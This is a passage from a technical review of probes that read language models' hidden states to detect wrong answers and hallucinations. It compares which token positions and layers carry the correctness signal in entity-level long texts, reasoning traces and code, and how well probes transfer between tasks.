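| *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* | Llama 3 and 3.2 (1B to 70B), Mistral-7B, Qwen3 (8B and 32B) | Assumed the answer token, with other positions as a robustness check | Varied, mainly to study attention knockout |
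| Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3 (0.6B, 8B and 32B) | Read the prompt's end and the second-to-last token, not the answer | Compared |
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-Small-24B | Assumed the tokens of named entities | Assumed 95% depth |
| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill (1.5B to 70B), QwQ-32B | Assumed the end of each stretch of reasoning, with earlier positions tried in one 8B model | Assumed the last layer |
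| Subhnil and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in thinking mode | Assumed one token per step | Compared, then fixed at layers 23 and 24 |

Only Orgad and colleagues compared the answer token with the usual fixed positions at every layer, using similarly sized models from two families. The closest evidence for a model with 70 billion parameters is indirect. Fujikawa and Sato's max-pooling detector outperformed last-token probes by a smaller margin in Llama-3.3-70B than in Llama-3.1-8B. Position may therefore matter less in the larger model, but their single-sentence answers are a weak test of this.

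Researchers have checked the layer pattern in more families, and it holds loosely, with the best layers in Qwen3-32B close to the output.

All the models in the table are open, so anyone can download them and read their hidden states. None of these studies locates correctness signals inside a closed frontier model of 2026, and it is unclear whether any developer has published such a study. Developers can train probes on their own models, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes doing so for harmful content. Outside researchers cannot locate the signals inside closed models, because commercial interfaces return text and sometimes token probabilities, but not hidden states.

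### Names and dates in long texts

A biography or a legal summary contains dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, so it has no single answer token, and one label for the whole text is of little use. Obeso and colleagues instead label each entity, which can be a person, an organisation, a place, a date, a quantity or a citation.

The prompts called for detailed answers about specialist topics, famous people, research literature and court cases, and the models could write up to 2,048 tokens. Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model with web search, then picked out the entities in each answer and marked them as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Entities with either of the last two labels counted as hallucinated. A human annotator agreed with the labels in 84 per cent of 50 cases. In a separate test with 904 planted errors, the procedure caught 80.6 per cent of them and wrongly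 flagged 15.8 per cent of the unchanged entities.

The probe gives every token $i$ a probability $p_i$ of belonging to a hallucinated entity. If $T$ is the set of all tokens and $S$ the set of entity spans, its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i \in T} w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_{s \in S} \mathrm{BCE}\Bigl(y_s,\, \max_{i \in s} p_i\Bigr),$$

where BCE is the same penalty that logistic regression uses, and $y$ is 1 for hallucinated and 0 for supported. Tokens outside any entity also get the label 0. The weight $w_i$ is 10 for entity tokens and 1 for all others, because otherwise the many easy background tokens would dominate.

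The second sum uses only the highest score in each span. In the false phrase "born in 2002", only the last token, "02", may be wrong. Suppose the probe scores the phrase's four tokens 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Before weighting, the first sum adds a penalty of about 7.0, because all four tokens are labelled false, while the second adds only 0.11. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe is first trained on a label for every token and by the end can give a high score to only the most informative token in a false span. For a supported entity, the highest score should be low, which requires every token in the span to score low.

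A second version of the detector adds LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices inside the language model's layers, so it also changes the model. The baselines are the entropy of the next-token distribution, perplexity (how improbable the written token was under the model) and semantic entropy. The table gives the AUC of the best baseline in each case.

| Test data | Model | Best baseline | Linear probe | With LoRA |
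|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH, competition problems | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
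| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On long texts, the linear probe beat the best baseline by 0.09 to 0.23. It did as well on HealthBench as on LongFact, although its training data included no HealthBench answers. Linear probes on the other three models, each trained on 2,000 of that model's own texts, scored 0.82 to 0.85 on LongFact. On short answers and mathematics, the smaller model's linear probe did slightly worse than the best baseline.

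The TriviaQA scores are higher than those of 2024, but the test was easier because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five, which removed questions with mixed results.

These results show that hidden states at entity tokens contain a correctness signal, in long texts and in models of up to 70 billion parameters. The probe does not seem to rely only on the kind of entity, for example by scoring all citations as likely errors, because its AUC was similar within each category. The signal is also present when a model processes text written by another model. In these tests, the AUC of a LoRA probe trained on the first model's own texts usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04.

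The experiment does not test whether the signal peaks at the entities. Training treats a high score on the comma after a false name as a mistake, and testing on long texts scores only the annotated spans, so the experiment could not reveal a stronger signal at the comma or the end of the sentence. Obeso and colleagues cite the 2024 finding as their reason for using the span maximum, but do not test it. A test could keep the entity labels and train further probes at the token before each entity, the token after it and the end of its sentence. The choice of layer is also an assumption. At 95 per cent depth, the probe reads layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, close to the output, where several other studies found a weaker signal.

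Entity labels also fit some errors badly. "Elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" can be false even though the academy and the year both exist, because the error is in how they relate to the person. In such cases, the annotating model sometimes marked a whole phrase. Half of the spans in one sample had at most five tokens, but one in ten had 13 or more, and labels on longer spans locate the error less precisely.

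Liang and Wang used the same kind of data with Qwen2.5-7B and report higher AUCs on LongFact, 0.902 for a linear probe and 0.953 for a small neural network. But the accuracies they list are identical to these AUCs to four decimal places. The two measures would hardly ever match so exactly, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong.

### Answers inside a reasoning trace

Reasoning models often reach an answer, recheck it, try another route and reach the same or a different answer. This let Zhang and colleagues collect many answers per problem. They started a new chunk of the reasoning trace wherever the model wrote a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash, another language model, extracted the answer from each chunk and compared it with the reference answer. Zhang and colleagues merged chunks without an answer into a neighbouring chunk that had one.

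Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network on the last layer's activations at the last token of each chunk. In many cases it worked best with no hidden units, as a linear probe. The models were QwQ-32B and five versions of R1-Distill, which DeepSeek made by training Llama and Qwen models on reasoning traces from its larger R1 model. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's AUC was 0.82 on school mathematics (GSM8K) and 0.84 on competition problems (MATH). For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, it was above 0.9 on the harder AIME competition. Zhang and colleagues state that all their probes scored above 0.7, but they report 0.67 for the 8B Llama model on KnowLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

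The end of a chunk is not necessarily an answer token, because the model may comment on its answer after stating it, and merging can add further text. In an experiment that comes close to a map of token positions, they trained a probe at the ends of paragraphs throughout each chunk, using R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH. Accuracy peaked at 79 per cent at the end of the chunk. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through, 10 points lower halfway and 5 points lower at the 95 per cent mark. This late rise fits the 2024 pattern, in which the signal strengthens as the answer appears, but showing a peak at the answer would require readings after it as well.

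They also found that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which writes only short reasoning, did much worse than one on its R1-Distill counterpart. They suggest that training on long traces strengthens the signal. The choice of token could explain part of the gap. For the instruct model, they probed the last token of the whole output. In a closely related model, Orgad and colleagues found that probing the answer token gave a much higher AUC on mathematics than probing the last token.

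*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* studies individual steps instead of answers, treating each sentence as a step. Its probe uses a weighted average of the sentence's tokens, in which the last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. Compared with a plain average over everything written so far, this raised AUC from 0.823 to 0.878 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.810 to 0.867 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.904 to 0.933 in an 8B version of R1-Distill. The gain could come from dropping earlier sentences, from favouring later tokens, or from both. In Llama, AUC fell from about 0.89 in the first third of a trace to about 0.82 in the last third, so new errors became harder to detect as the text grew.

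### When the answer appears several times

Suppose a model calculates that Jim travels 2 miles, checks the sum, gets 3, finds a mistake, returns to 2 and finally replies "2 miles". The trace states the right answer three times and a wrong answer once. Orgad and colleagues' definition of exact answer tokens disregards whatever the model writes afterwards, so each of the four statements qualifies when it appears. A detector that uses the first "2" would read a very different vector from one that uses the last "2".

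The final statement often just repeats an answer already in the trace, and the hidden state there can contain information from every earlier check and hesitation. A high AUC at the final answer might therefore come from information that the model computed much earlier. The answer can also be settled long before the model writes it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict which answer option R1-Distill-Qwen models would choose. The successful probes could predict the choice long before the reasoning ended, but many others failed, possibly because their training was unstable. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied the hidden state of a single reasoning token into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. This often produced the right answer, even when the original reasoning had ended in a wrong one.

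Repetition can also distort a probe's score. If a model finds the right answer and confirms it five times, that one problem supplies six correct examples. A probe could score well on them by detecting that the model is confirming an answer.

Features of the visible text are therefore an important baseline. Subhnil and colleagues compared their probe with a classifier using 11 such features, including how often the model backtracks and where the final answer appears. On difficult mathematics problems, the probe predicted the final outcome with an AUC of 0.81 in both Qwen3 models. The text classifier reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The difference is statistically reliable but smaller than the 0.05 they had decided in advance would count as evidence that the probe uses information from the hidden states. In about half the traces, though, the position they read for the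 final step lay in an earlier step. The probe may have missed the final answer in those traces, so the result doesn't rule out a stronger signal at the answer itself.

They also looked for the step at which a trace goes wrong. They let the model continue several times from various points in each trace and counted how often it reached the right answer. They defined the failing step as the first one after which the success rate stays at or below 10 per cent. No single probe located it better than a simple rule that guessed a late step from the trace's length. In the 8B model, the probe wrongly gave a final score of at least 0.5, meaning "probably right", to 81 per cent of the traces with a failing step, but to only 47 per cent of the wrong traces that had remained recoverable throughout.

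*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests that could help show whether a detector relies on the answer or the reasoning. One replaces the final answer with the correct one and leaves the reasoning unchanged, while the other deletes the sentences that announce the answer. Several detectors changed their behaviour considerably, so they had relied partly on the answer. These detectors use only text, but the same edits would work for probes. If replacing the answer changes the score of a probe at the final answer, the probe uses information about the answer itself, but if the score hardly changes, it probably relies on the reasoning.

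Other work suggests that noise in reasoning traces hinders detection. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) reports that removing uninformative steps improves a range of detectors. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) warns that detectors trained on ordinary hidden states may learn a trace's style instead of its correctness. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that even prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step can make existing detectors less effective.

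### Outputs without a short answer

The idea of an exact answer token applies only when a small part of the response determines whether it is correct. In a summary, any sentence may misstate the source. Orgad and colleagues suggest probing a summary's most meaningful entities, but a summary can also be wrong because it omits something, and there is no token to probe for the missing content.

A proof can state the right theorem and still be invalid because of one step in the middle. The conclusion is correct either way, so its tokens are a poor place to look for signs of the error. A probe would have to examine every step, as *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) does for reasoning traces by measuring how unusual each change in hidden states is between steps. Subhnil and colleagues' results suggest that finding the decisive step is much harder than predicting that something went wrong.

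In code, almost any token can matter, since one wrong comparison sign can make a program fail its tests. One might therefore treat the whole program as the answer and its last token as the last answer token. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025) compared positions and layers in three models with about seven billion parameters, on short Python exercises. The best position was the last token of the code in Code Llama, and the last token of the whole response in DeepSeek Coder and MagiCoder. The best layer also differed between models, and the paper concludes that no single position or layer works for all of them.

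Partly for this reason, some work on code uses more than one token. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares probes that read one token, several fixed tokens and the full sequence of code tokens. All of these probes use the final layer, so the comparison can't show whether the layer pattern extends to code.

### The same place but a different direction

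Orgad and colleagues found the peak at the answer tokens in nearly all of their ten datasets. A probe trained on one dataset mostly did not work on the others, even though it would read the same kind of token.

The two findings are compatible because a probe needs a direction as well as a place. Let $u_B$ be the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers in task B, and let $w_A$ be the weights of a probe trained on task A. The average scores that this probe gives to right and wrong answers in task B differ by

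$$w_A^\top u_B .$$

If the two vectors are perpendicular, the product is zero and the probe typically does no better than chance, even if a probe trained on task B would do very well at the same token and layer. If the product is negative, the probe tends to rank wrong answers above right ones.

To test transfer, Orgad and colleagues chose the best token and layer for each dataset, trained probes at that token and layer on the other nine datasets, and tested them on the chosen one. They reported the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC, so that a reversed signal would also count. No probe can score below 0.5 on this measure, and a useless one will usually score slightly above it. Most of the scores for Mistral-7B-Instruct were above 0.5, but that does not by itself show that the probes transferred. Anyone using such a probe as a detector would also need to know in advance whether a high score meant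 a correct or an incorrect answer.

The transferred probes rarely beat a stricter baseline, the lowest logit among the answer tokens, which needs no training. Most of the exceptions were between tasks that require similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies, which all require facts from memory, and among Winobias, Winogrande and NLI, which require common sense. Transfer from TriviaQA to Math worked better than transfer from Math to TriviaQA, and Orgad and colleagues could not explain why.

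*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with probes on the last layer at the token that ends the response. The probes generally failed to transfer between tasks, except between some related ones, and the directions for different tasks were close to perpendicular.

How well a probe transfers to new kinds of statements also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated ones. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on the simple statements. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUC on the negated statements was close to 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Someone who chose a layer by its score on the simple statements could easily have picked one that failed on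 the negated ones.

Results on reasoning traces are mixed. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' AUCs for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH. The MATH probe also transfers to logic with little loss. On KnowLogic, it scored only 0.04 below the probe trained on that dataset, which itself reached only 0.67. In the other direction, the KnowLogic probe did better on AIME than either mathematics probe.

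Obeso and colleagues' entity probes did well on MATH without any mathematical training examples. For Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.864, compared with 0.793 for the best baseline. The baselines did not include the lowest logit among the answer tokens, which had an AUC of 0.89 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the 2024 study's easier word problems. The entity probes' advantage might therefore be smaller if that baseline were included. On factual text, probes trained only on short TriviaQA answers scored about 0.10 lower on long texts than probes trained on long texts, however many short examples they had. Probes trained only on long texts lost less than 0.05 on short answers.

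More varied training data may solve part of the problem. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that in Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on one unusual form of lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, meaning it usually ranked false statements above true ones. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on each, but because its training data included examples from every domain, this result does not show that it would work on a new one.
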